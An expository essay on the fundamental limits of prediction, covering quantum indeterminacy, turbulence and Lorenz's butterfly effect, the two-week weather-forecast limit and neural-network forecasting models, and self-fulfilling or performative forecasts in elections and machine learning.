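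A forecaster might settle for less than certainty, and want only slightly better odds than quantum theory gives. Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argued that even this is impossible. Take a pair of entangled particles for which each result is 50/50, and suppose that some extra information raised the chance of +1 in the first laboratory to 60%. A measurement at a slightly different angle in the second laboratory almost always gives the same result, so its chance of +1 must also be close to 60%. The argument moves back and forth between the laboratories in small turns until it reaches a measurement that almost always gives the opposite of the first result. The chance of +1 there must be close to 60% by the chain and close to 40% by the last comparison. With N angles in each laboratory, the small mismatches along the whole chain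 add up to only

$$I_N = 2N\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4N}\right)$$

which is 0.012 when N is 100. That leaves room for extra information to shift the 50% by less than one percentage point on average, and the room vanishes as N grows.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that an experimenter's choice of setting is free, in the sense that it is uncorrelated with everything except events that a light signal from it could reach. Critics object that this assumes more than freedom. Leegwater's *An impossibility theorem for Parameter Independent hidden variable theories* (2017) points out that the definition immediately excludes any theory in which a distant setting affects the probabilities of results here. Defenders reply, as Del Santo and Gisin report, that Bell understood free variables in the same way. A separate objection concerns the step from entangled pairs to every quantum measurement.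 Hermens (2020), in *Completely real?*, accepts weaker versions of the result but finds that the general claim relies on an unstated assumption about how any hidden details would change over time.

Bohmian mechanics, developed by Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, is the best-known exception to the proof. In this theory, every particle has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* explains that when a particle passes through a screen with two slits, its starting position and the wave determine which slit it goes through and where it lands. Laplace's demon, observing such a universe from outside, could predict every quantum event in it.

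Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì (1992), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, showed that observers inside a typical Bohmian universe cannot know particle positions more exactly than ordinary quantum theory allows, however good their instruments are. A forecaster would therefore give the same probabilities, and have the same irreducible error, whether it believed in Bohm's hidden positions or in pure chance. The limit also holds in the many-worlds interpretation, where every outcome happens but nobody can work out in advance which one they will see. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) gives a more general reason for the limit, which is that observers who could read hidden information and use it to predict better could also send signals faster than light.

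One version of Bohm's theory allows exceptions to the uncertainty principle. Valentini (2024), in *The trouble with pilot-wave theory*, argues that the principle is an accident of our circumstances. By analogy, people in a world at one uniform temperature could not run a heat engine, and might mistake that for a law of nature. He thinks particles settled into a comparable equilibrium soon after the big bang, but some exotic matter may have escaped it. Anyone who found and controlled such matter could track other particles more precisely than quantum theory permits. Nobody has found any, and Valentini says that measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe neither support nor exclude the effect he expects. *First constraint on Born-rule violations at high-energy colliders (2026)* adds that physicists have not tested the rule for quantum probabilities very well, given how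 fundamental it is. The limit is thus well supported in known physics, though a superintelligence might find exceptions to it.

If the floor holds, someone can easily make their choice between two routes unpredictable by using a quantum random-number generator. No forecaster, however intelligent, would then have more than a 50% chance of predicting the route.

### How fast the uncertainty grows

Most things people want to predict are much larger than a photon, so the floor matters only if something magnifies it. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how many collisions this takes. The more exactly someone fixes a ball's sideways position, the less certain its sideways speed becomes, and the uncertain speed blurs its position by the time of the next collision. For 160-gram billiard balls that roll at one metre per second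 and travel a metre between collisions, the best compromise leaves an uncertainty of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Each collision multiplies this by

$$1 + \frac{2l}{r} \approx 70$$

where l is the distance between collisions and r is the ball's radius, 2.9 cm. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball, and nobody can say which ball it will hit next. Bumper cars, whose errors grow only fivefold each time, take 25 collisions. For molecules of air, the uncertainty is already too large before the first.

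With a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, a forecaster could predict the billiard balls' paths through two or three collisions, and perfect instruments would add only five or six more.

Albrecht and Phillips go further and trace all the randomness that people successfully describe with probabilities to quantum events. Their example of a tossed coin is less convincing. They calculate that an uncertainty of a millisecond in the nerves of the hand changes the number of turns by about half, but the coin in their calculation spins more than 600 times a second, much faster than a thumb can flick it. Also, someone who films the coin as it leaves the hand doesn't need to predict the nerves.

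Boekholt and colleagues reported in 2020 that some orbits of three bodies are sensitive to changes smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. The planets' orbits are far less sensitive. Each extra digit of precision extends their forecast by 10 million years, so improving the measurement of the Earth's position from 15 metres to the Planck length, if that were possible, would add about 360 million years.

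### When smaller errors grow faster

In all these examples, reducing the error still extends the forecast. Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that in some fluids, further reductions eventually extend it by almost nothing. Such a fluid would obey deterministic equations, but no observer could distinguish it from one governed by chance.

Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and large eddies pass their energy to smaller ones. If this happens at a rate ε per kilogram, air in an eddy of size ℓ moves at a speed u for which u³/ℓ is roughly ε. The eddy therefore turns over in a time of about

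$$\tau(\ell) = \frac{\ell}{u} \approx \varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

An eddy half as wide turns over in 63% of the time. Lorenz reasoned that ignorance about eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as wide after about one turnover of the wider ones. If the ignorance starts at extremely small scales, the time it takes to reach the largest eddies is

$$T = \tau_L\left(1 + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-4/3} + \dots\right) = \frac{\tau_L}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,\tau_L$$

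where τ_L is the turnover time of the largest eddies. A forecaster who can see eddies down to about an eighth of the largest size already gets 2.0 of those 2.7 turnovers. Seeing down to a thousandth gives 2.68, and perfect vision below that adds less than 0.03. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* notes that the largest eddies dominate the sum, so the horizon hardly depends on how small the smallest eddies are. In Lorenz's words, which *Beyond chaos* (2025) quotes, the period of predictability "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

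Real air does have a smallest eddy. Near the ground, viscosity smooths out anything below about half a millimetre, and eddies of that size turn over in about 0.02 seconds. Errors too small to disturb even these eddies grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, so better measurements could in principle still extend the forecast. But suppose such errors grow 2.7 times in each turnover of the smallest eddies, and the largest eddies are a kilometre across. To gain five more minutes, about one turnover of the largest eddies, the forecaster would have to shrink the initial error by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁵⁰⁰.

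The random motion of air molecules produces thermal noise vastly larger than such an error. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether this noise alone could randomise large eddies. They could not simulate real air because its Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its viscosity, is too high. The value for air near the ground is about 230 million, whereas the best simulations with thermal noise reach about 500. They instead used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of each size with a single number and halves the size at each step.

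Bandak and colleagues ran the model many times from exactly the same state, changing only the random noise. The runs first diverged in the smallest eddies, and the differences then spread to larger ones. In eddies a few millimetres across, the velocities came to vary 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the noise could have caused directly. The range of results settled into the same pattern with two different kinds of noise, and that pattern is predictable even though no single run is. The randomness remains even as the noise that triggers it shrinks towards nothing, an effect physicists call spontaneous stochasticity.

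For eddies wider than about 10 centimetres, the time until noise randomised them was

$$t = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

With ε = 0.04 m²/s³, a typical value near the ground, ε^(−1/3) is about 2.9. Eddies one metre across therefore become unpredictable after about 10 seconds, 100-metre eddies after three and a half minutes, and kilometre-wide eddies after 17 minutes. The formula describes turbulence in the lowest kilometre or so of the atmosphere and cannot be applied directly to a cyclone.

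Nobody has shown that, in the full equations for a three-dimensional fluid, the forecast horizon stays fixed as the initial disturbance shrinks towards zero. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) states that researchers had never tested this, even on a computer, and *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) still describes a full understanding as out of reach. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* sets out a weakness in Lorenz's original model, which used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy among eddies that critics thought did not belong with those equations. But simulations of the full equations have confirmed that errors spread from smaller scales to larger ones, according to *Beyond chaos*.

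A laboratory device might help answer this question. In *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, Tuteri and Freitas (2026) simulated a chain of pendulums in which each link is half as long and half as heavy as the one before. Turnover times also halve from link to link, so Lorenz's sum becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds 2. They ran each of 64 starting states 128 times with different thermal noise. The tips of the chains separated first, and the uncertainty reached the large links within about 0.3 of a large link's typical rotation period. This is evidence that Lorenz's mechanism doesn't depend on properties specific to fluids. Tuteri and Freitas say they still need to check whether the large links' behaviour settles to a fixed pattern as friction approaches zero and the chain gets longer, and nobody has built the chain yet.

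Current forecasts may fail for more ordinary reasons. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that errors at the largest scales dominated from the start. Better instruments would help reduce those errors.

### What a predictor can collect and store

A forecaster cannot know about light that has not reached it yet, as in Ismael's example of the distant star. The delay is more than eight minutes for a flare on the Sun. It hardly matters for most events on Earth, because light could cross the planet's diameter in about a twentieth of a second.

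Memory is a harder constraint. To record the position and velocity of one molecule of air to ten digits takes six numbers, or about 200 bits. With one bit stored on each atom, a record of the whole atmosphere would need about a hundred times as many atoms as the atmosphere contains. Physics may allow much denser storage. *Does Probability become Fuzzy in Small Regions of Spacetime?* (2007) uses a general limit on the information that a region can hold, given its radius R and energy E:

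$$I \leq \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits, so less than a tonne could in principle hold the record of the atmosphere, though nobody knows how to build such a memory. The paper also estimates that an observer who could use all of the universe's roughly 10⁹⁰ bits could determine a probability to about 45 digits, far more than any forecast needs.

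The forecaster could not collect the atmospheric record, because measuring a molecule disturbs it. Locating a nitrogen molecule to within its own radius leaves its velocity uncertain by at least 7 metres per second. By the time it hits another molecule, about a billionth of a second later, its position is uncertain by about 40 times its radius.

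## What weather forecasting shows about computing and measurement

Weather forecasters predict the weather without measuring every molecule, and their results are the best natural test of what limits prediction. Their computers, models and instruments have all improved greatly over six decades.

Forecasters usually judge a forecast by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is around 5.5 kilometres, and its variations show where the large weather systems are. Forecasters subtract the normal height for the time of year from both the forecast map and the real one, then calculate the correlation between the results. By convention, a forecast is useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the range of the best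 forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Hurricane forecasts improved faster, and by 2016 five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

Lorenz had foreseen the gain from 7 to 10 days. His 1982 paper, *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, compared forecasts made at different times for the same day by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the leading global models. The differences between them showed how fast errors would grow in the model even if its physics were correct. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

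Forecasts for the southern hemisphere are evidence that better measurements mattered. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses the same computer and model for the whole globe, but its southern forecasts used to be clearly worse than its northern ones because the southern oceans have few weather stations. Satellites now observe the south densely, and the difference has almost disappeared.

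### Where the two-week limit comes from

People often say that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces this two-week limit to the American meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. A modeller who showed Charney a similar experiment recalls in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that the difference between two nearly identical model runs stopped growing after about three weeks.

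An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If errors of every size doubled at that rate, instruments ten times more accurate would have extended forecasts by almost 17 days. The two-week limit given in 1966 therefore depended on the quality of the measurements. It became a limit in principle only when combined with Lorenz's 1969 argument that smaller errors grow faster.

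Zhang and colleagues distinguish practical predictability, which is how far ahead people can forecast with realistic errors in their model and starting data, from intrinsic predictability, which is how far ahead they could forecast if both were nearly perfect. To estimate the two limits, they ran ECMWF's model at a grid spacing of 9 kilometres from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten runs whose starting states differed by about as much as the measurement error at the time, and ten more whose starting states differed by a tenth of that. After 10 to 12 days, the runs with the larger differences were no more alike than random days from the same season. The runs with the smaller differences took 14 to 15 days to reach that point.

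One pair of forecast runs began with almost the same weather on 24 December 2015. Neither predicted the cold spell that reached northern Europe 15 days later, and one predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out normal or slightly warm.

Because all the runs for a given date used the same model, the experiment leaves out model error. It therefore gives a rough comparison of computing with measurement. Real forecasts were already useful for 9 or 10 days, so a perfect model with the same data could have added only a day or two. Cutting the starting error to a tenth would add another 3 to 5 days, and halving it would add about two. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters also need computing to estimate the present state of the atmosphere from scattered readings, so a better method could reduce the starting error without new instruments.

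Further improvements in measurement would bring much less. Zhang and colleagues found that the error closely followed the equation

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1 - \varepsilon)$$

where ε is the error as a share of its final size, a is the rate at which errors in large weather systems grow, and b is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small-scale processes add new error. While ε is small, the last bracket is close to 1, and the time for the error to grow from ε₀ to a tolerance Δ is

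$$T \approx \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{\Delta + b/a}{\varepsilon_0 + b/a}$$

This is the earlier horizon formula with b/a added to both errors. Once the starting error is well below b/a, reducing it further barely extends the forecast. On the fitted curve, reductions beyond the first factor of ten would add only hours or even minutes.

The curve describes the real atmosphere only if errors grow there as they do in the model. A single pair of runs with an American model on a 3-kilometre grid gave similar results, but both models could share a mistake. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models might change the estimate.

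The two-week figure also applies only to large weather systems. In the same experiment, features smaller than 1,000 kilometres became unpredictable in less than 10 days, and those smaller than 200 kilometres in less than 3 days. *Predictability of global AI weather models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a limit of one or two days for local rainfall and one to three days for the strength of a mature tropical cyclone.

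### Forecasts from neural networks

In the last few years, neural networks have overtaken the physics-based models on most standard measures. The best known include Pangu-Weather from Huawei, GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's own AIFS. Their developers train them on about 40 years of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to turn a global weather map into the map 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it repeats the step using its own output as input. GenCast and one version of AIFS produce many possible futures from the same data, which gives forecasters probabilities.

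Once trained, a neural network needs far less computing to make a forecast than a physics-based model does. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks run up to 10,000 or even 100,000 times faster. When ECMWF began running its network, AIFS, daily in February 2025, it said that AIFS used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025).

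AIFS is also more accurate than the physics-based model. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that its errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller beyond the first few days. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is worth half a day to a day of extra warning. By comparison, the physics-based model's best upgrade in more than a decade improved its scores by several per cent. AIFS locates tropical cyclones more accurately, but usually underestimates their strength. Its grid is also coarser, with points 31 kilometres apart, so ECMWF still relies on the physics-based model for fine detail.

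Google DeepMind's networks have forecast hurricanes especially well. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that they were beating the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts for a second season. The company says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

So the computing power available to run a forecast does not limit predictions of large weather systems. A network that uses a thousandth of the energy predicts them better from nearly the same starting data. Its advantage must come mainly from a better model of how weather develops, which supports the view that some of the error in earlier forecasts was avoidable. But the better model extends forecasts by at most about a day, while a tenfold improvement in measurement might extend them by 3 to 5 days.

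The networks also depend on a great deal of computing done elsewhere. In *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that physics-based models produce the networks' training data and usually their starting maps. The current ensemble version of AIFS, for example, starts from ECMWF's physics-based estimate of the present atmosphere. They conclude that AI "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physics-based models. They add that networks can do worse than those models on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from the networks' training data.

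Some of the newest improvements come from better use of measurements. Google DeepMind's latest model takes in recent satellite images directly and learns from rain estimates and weather-station readings. *WeatherNext 3*, the paper describing the model, reports that the satellite images give it newer observations than a physics-based starting map contains, and that its rain forecasts are significantly better than those of earlier global models.

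More computing has so far done little to improve forecasts several weeks ahead, when the influence of the starting state has mostly faded and only averages and probabilities remain predictable. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) used one network to simulate about 15,000 years of weather and trained a second on the result. The second network's forecasts for the weeks ahead were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But training on simulated weather can't correct the simulator's errors, so this doesn't show that longer forecasts are impossible.

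### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast a month ahead. They used a small version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 kilometres at the equator, and 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. For each start time, they ran a forecast from the ERA5 map and compared it with the actual weather. They then worked backwards through the neural network to find how each number in the starting map affected the final error, adjusted the map slightly to reduce that error, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times. They first fitted the first two days, then extended the period three days at a time, up to 14 days. For 61 of the start times they continued to 32 days, using more digits in the calculations.

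The mean squared error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, so the typical error fell by about 63%. The squared error fell by at least 77% in every forecast. In the 61 longer cases, the forecasts remained useful by the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the ordinary ones for 33 days. The changes to the starting maps were about as large as normal measurement errors, so forecasters could not have ruled out the adjusted maps at the time.

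Vonich and Hakim argued that such results would be hard to explain unless large-scale weather was predictable up to a month ahead. They reasoned that if two weeks were a true limit, no starting state should give a useful forecast beyond it.

Lorenz's doubling rule shows why this does not follow. The rule produces a series of numbers, each above or below ½. For any list of 20 such results, even one made by tossing a coin, some starting number reproduces the list exactly. Someone who knew the tosses could find that number afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict them. Likewise, a search that uses records of the later weather can store information about that weather in the starting state of a chaotic weather model.

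The weather experiment is harder to fit than a list of coin tosses, because the starting maps contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce. The adjustments also made physical sense. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of the changes were probably real corrections. But all 27.5 days of useful skill fell within the 32 days used to make the adjustments. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, but a run that closely matches the real weather on day 14 should stay accurate for some time afterwards, just as a new forecast started that day would.

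A forecaster could not have reused the adjustments either. Adding the average adjustment to every starting map reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. The adjustments for temperature and wind also lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within about a day and a half.

To find out how much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted maps to Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most on day four, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of its forecasts became worse. The test was somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather because it uses one starting map and GraphCast uses two, so it received only half of the adjusted data. Even so, much of the improvement evidently came from starting maps that compensated for GraphCast's faults.

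Their November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing initial-condition and model error using machine-learning weather models*, tested this by adjusting the network too. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they again used hindsight to reduce the error over the following ten days.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| The starting maps | 79% |
| The network | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
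| The network, separately for each day of the forecast | 87% |

Correcting the model therefore helped about as much as correcting the starting state, and correcting both added almost nothing. If the starting maps and the network had each caused a separate part of the error, correcting both should have helped much more. Instead, either set of adjustments could remove most of the error that the other removed. Changing just 1,536 numbers in the network, compared with 10.8 million in the starting maps, cut the day-ten error by 71%. This weakens the argument that the search had too little freedom to fit the weather artificially.

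Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They changed the starting maps only when the change improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted GraphCast itself. These maps alone reduced the typical error in the 500-hectopascal height over ten days by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Maps made without the check reduced it by 79% and 14%. The 21 to 31% range is a better guide to how much improved starting data might help forecasts, though it still depends on hindsight and the two models may share errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer intrinsic limit.

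### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for finding such a limit. Meteorologists use "butterfly effect" to mean the faster growth of smaller errors that Lorenz proposed in 1969, which goes beyond ordinary chaos. Tiny disturbances to the winds grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but in the usual neural networks small disturbances grow no faster than larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested four of the newer models that give probabilities, including GenCast and AIFS, on only one start date. All four made skilful forecasts but struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

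Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They first trained 12 networks of identical design on data from a simplified system of equations, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow quantities interact with 256 fast ones. The data varied in completeness. The network trained on only the slow quantities, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but had no butterfly effect. The network trained on the complete data behaved much more like the true system, with small errors growing rapidly, but its forecasts of the slow quantities were about seven times worse.

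Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small processes on the large ones. It doesn't have to simulate the small processes, so it avoids the errors they would add. Such networks can also predict past weather from present weather. One that they trained to do this was skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its counterpart trained to predict the future. Physical equations break down almost at once when run backwards, because friction and mixing destroy the information needed to reverse their effects.

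Hassanzadeh and colleagues then examined Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its developers meant the short steps to fill the gaps between the long ones, but the researchers ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour network's for only 2.0 days. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a physics-based model.

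Part of this drop has a simpler explanation. The 24-hour network needs nine steps to forecast nine days, while the 1-hour network needs 48 steps to forecast two, and each step adds error. Kieu had already found that a simple network made better forecasts when it predicted the target date directly than when it took many small steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also avoid calling the rapid error growth in the 1-hour network a true butterfly effect, partly because the network produces fine detail that is barely present in the real data. The experiment with Lorenz's equations is stronger evidence because they knew the true system and changed only the data.

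That experiment matters for the 30-day forecasts because it shows that a model can forecast well while greatly understating how fast real errors grow. In the network trained on coarse data, errors in the slow quantities grew about eight times more slowly than in the system it was imitating. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that the missing error growth in GraphCast might not be a defect, because large-scale weather may depend only weakly on small-scale errors. They could still be right about the atmosphere, but GraphCast's behaviour is poor evidence for it.

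The two sides disagree less about the near future of forecasting than about later improvements. When Vonich and Hakim slightly disturbed GraphCast's starting maps, the errors doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the starting error adds 3.3 days, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found. Each further tenfold cut would add another 3.3 days in GraphCast, but hours at most on the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted.

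### What experiment would decide it

Researchers can find a good starting state for a month-long forecast in hindsight, at least for GraphCast, but nobody has shown how to find one in advance. To test whether this is possible, they could adjust the starting map using only observations made before the forecast begins, for example by requiring the model to reproduce the previous two weeks. They would keep only changes that help several different models, including a physics-based one, and then publish forecasts for the next 30 days. They would repeat this for hundreds of dates and score the results against weather stations and balloons, because ERA5 has its own errors. If the forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard well beyond two weeks, the supposed limit would be wrong. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the observations might be too sparse to reveal the right starting state.

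A simulation could test whether success in hindsight is evidence that the weather was predictable. Zhang and colleagues' model produces pairs of runs that start almost identically but have unrelated weather after 15 days. Researchers could train a network like GraphCast on coarse output from that model, then search for starting maps from which its forecasts follow each run for a month. If the search succeeded for both runs, it would have worked even though nobody could have known in advance which future was coming, and the 30-day result would not be evidence about the real atmosphere. If it failed for both after about two weeks, its success with real weather would suggest that the atmosphere is more predictable than the physics-based models imply. The same test would take much less computing with Lorenz's slow and fast quantities.

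## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike storms, people react to forecasts about them. A social system in which this happens is called reflexive. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton named its best-known effect the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts his example of an imaginary bank run. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank then fails, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. A forecast can also make itself false, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

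The investor George Soros based his account of markets on such feedback. Popper had taught him at the London School of Economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Soros argued that share prices change companies' prospects as well as reflecting them. One of his examples was the American conglomerates of the 1960s. Suppose a company has a million shares, each earning $1 a year, and investors pay $20 a share because they expect growth. It buys a less promising company that also earns $1 million but is worth only $10 million, and pays with 500,000 new shares. Earnings per share rise to $1.33, as investors expected, although neither business has improved. Investors may then pay even more for the shares, until the company runs out of firms to buy and the process reverses.

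The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions defeat economic forecasting. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) describes how he also claimed that the idea of perfect foresight contradicts itself. His example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on the train, and the reasoning never ends. If both had perfect foresight, Holmes would be sure to escape and Moriarty would be sure to catch him.

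### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can influence people and still come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. As in the lamp problem, a published forecast p comes true only if it equals R(p), the outcome once people have reacted. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that R is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, the gap R(p) − p starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below as p rises from 0 to 1. The gap changes without jumps, so it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast comes true.

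Suppose some voters desert a candidate who seems to be winning, and her share of the vote is

$$R(p) = 0.6 - 0.2p$$

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, and a published forecast lowers her share by one fifth of the forecast figure. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, she gets 48%. If the pollster publishes 50%, she gets 50%, so the forecast is correct even though it changed how people voted.

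If voters react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no such forecast. Suppose the candidate gets 55% if the forecast is 50% or lower, because her worried supporters turn out to vote, and 45% if it is any higher, because they stay at home. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low and every forecast above it is too high, so the pollster will miss by at least five points. The lamp that does the opposite of its forecast is an extreme case of the same problem.

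Votes come in whole numbers, so an electorate's response to a forecast can't be perfectly continuous. This hardly matters if millions of voters each respond at a slightly different forecast value, because the total then moves in tiny steps and some forecast will be almost exactly right. Large jumps are more likely when one institution applies a fixed rule. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to any student whose predicted chance of success falls below a threshold.

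The theorem is also less reassuring when a forecast must be right on average across many possible states of an economy. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

Even where a self-confirming forecast exists, the forecaster can't find it without knowing how people will react. Voters may respond to a forecast by moving towards the leading party, which researchers call a bandwagon effect, or towards the trailing one, an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

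### Learning from the reaction

A pollster who doesn't know the formula could publish each result as the next forecast. In the first example, a forecast of 60% would be followed by forecasts of 48%, 50.4% and 49.92%. Each error is a fifth of the one before, with the opposite sign.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine-learning models, whose developers often retrain them on data that earlier versions have influenced. A bank's model may predict that an applicant is likely to default, for example, and the bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other available model would do better on the data that appear once the first is in use. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. They proved that after k rounds of retraining, the distance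 from the stable point is at most

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \times \text{the starting distance}$$

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β how much such a shift changes the slope of the training error, and γ how sharply that error curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining reaches the stable point if εβ/γ is below 1. For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the outcome only has to move less than the forecast does. In the election it moves a fifth as much.

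If people react more strongly, retraining can miss a stable point even when one exists. Suppose the vote share is 1.1 − 1.2p for forecasts between 10% and 90%. A forecast of 50% would still come true, but a pollster who started at 55% and kept publishing the last result would go to 44%, 57.2% and 41.4%, moving further from 50% each time. If the pollster moved only halfway towards each result, the forecasts would approach 50%, going to 49.5% and then 50.05%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar remedy, which adds a penalty that slows retraining and prevents large jumps. It warns that some methods for reaching stability may increase bias.

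If the outcome doesn't respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no stable forecast for retraining to reach. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome reacts to the forecast as the lamp does, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Perdomo's later paper avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. The method records past forecasts and outcomes. To choose each new forecast, it tries a value and adds up the past errors, giving more weight to forecasts near that value. If those forecasts were mostly too low, it tries a higher value, and if they were mostly too high, a lower one, until the weighted errors cancel. Their total varies smoothly with the value tried, even if people's reactions do not, so the argument from 1954 applies to the total instead. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules used along the way. Perdomo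 proved that its forecasts are calibrated on average however people react, so that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a similarly general result about retraining. Retraining converges to performative stability with any learning method whose average error, over time, becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. No single forecast is stable in the 1, 0, 1, 0 example, so the result can hold there only for a mixture of forecasts.

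These results answer Morgenstern's objection for repeated forecasts, such as those for loans, traffic or exam results. They help much less with a single election or war, because the forecaster gets no chance to learn how people react to the forecast.

### When a stable forecast is a bad one

Calibrated forecasts can be almost useless. Perdomo imagines an event that is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who announces 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half is right on average, since the event follows 51% of the first forecasts and 49.1% of the second. The forecaster's Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could get here. Always announcing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time and give a score of 0.01.

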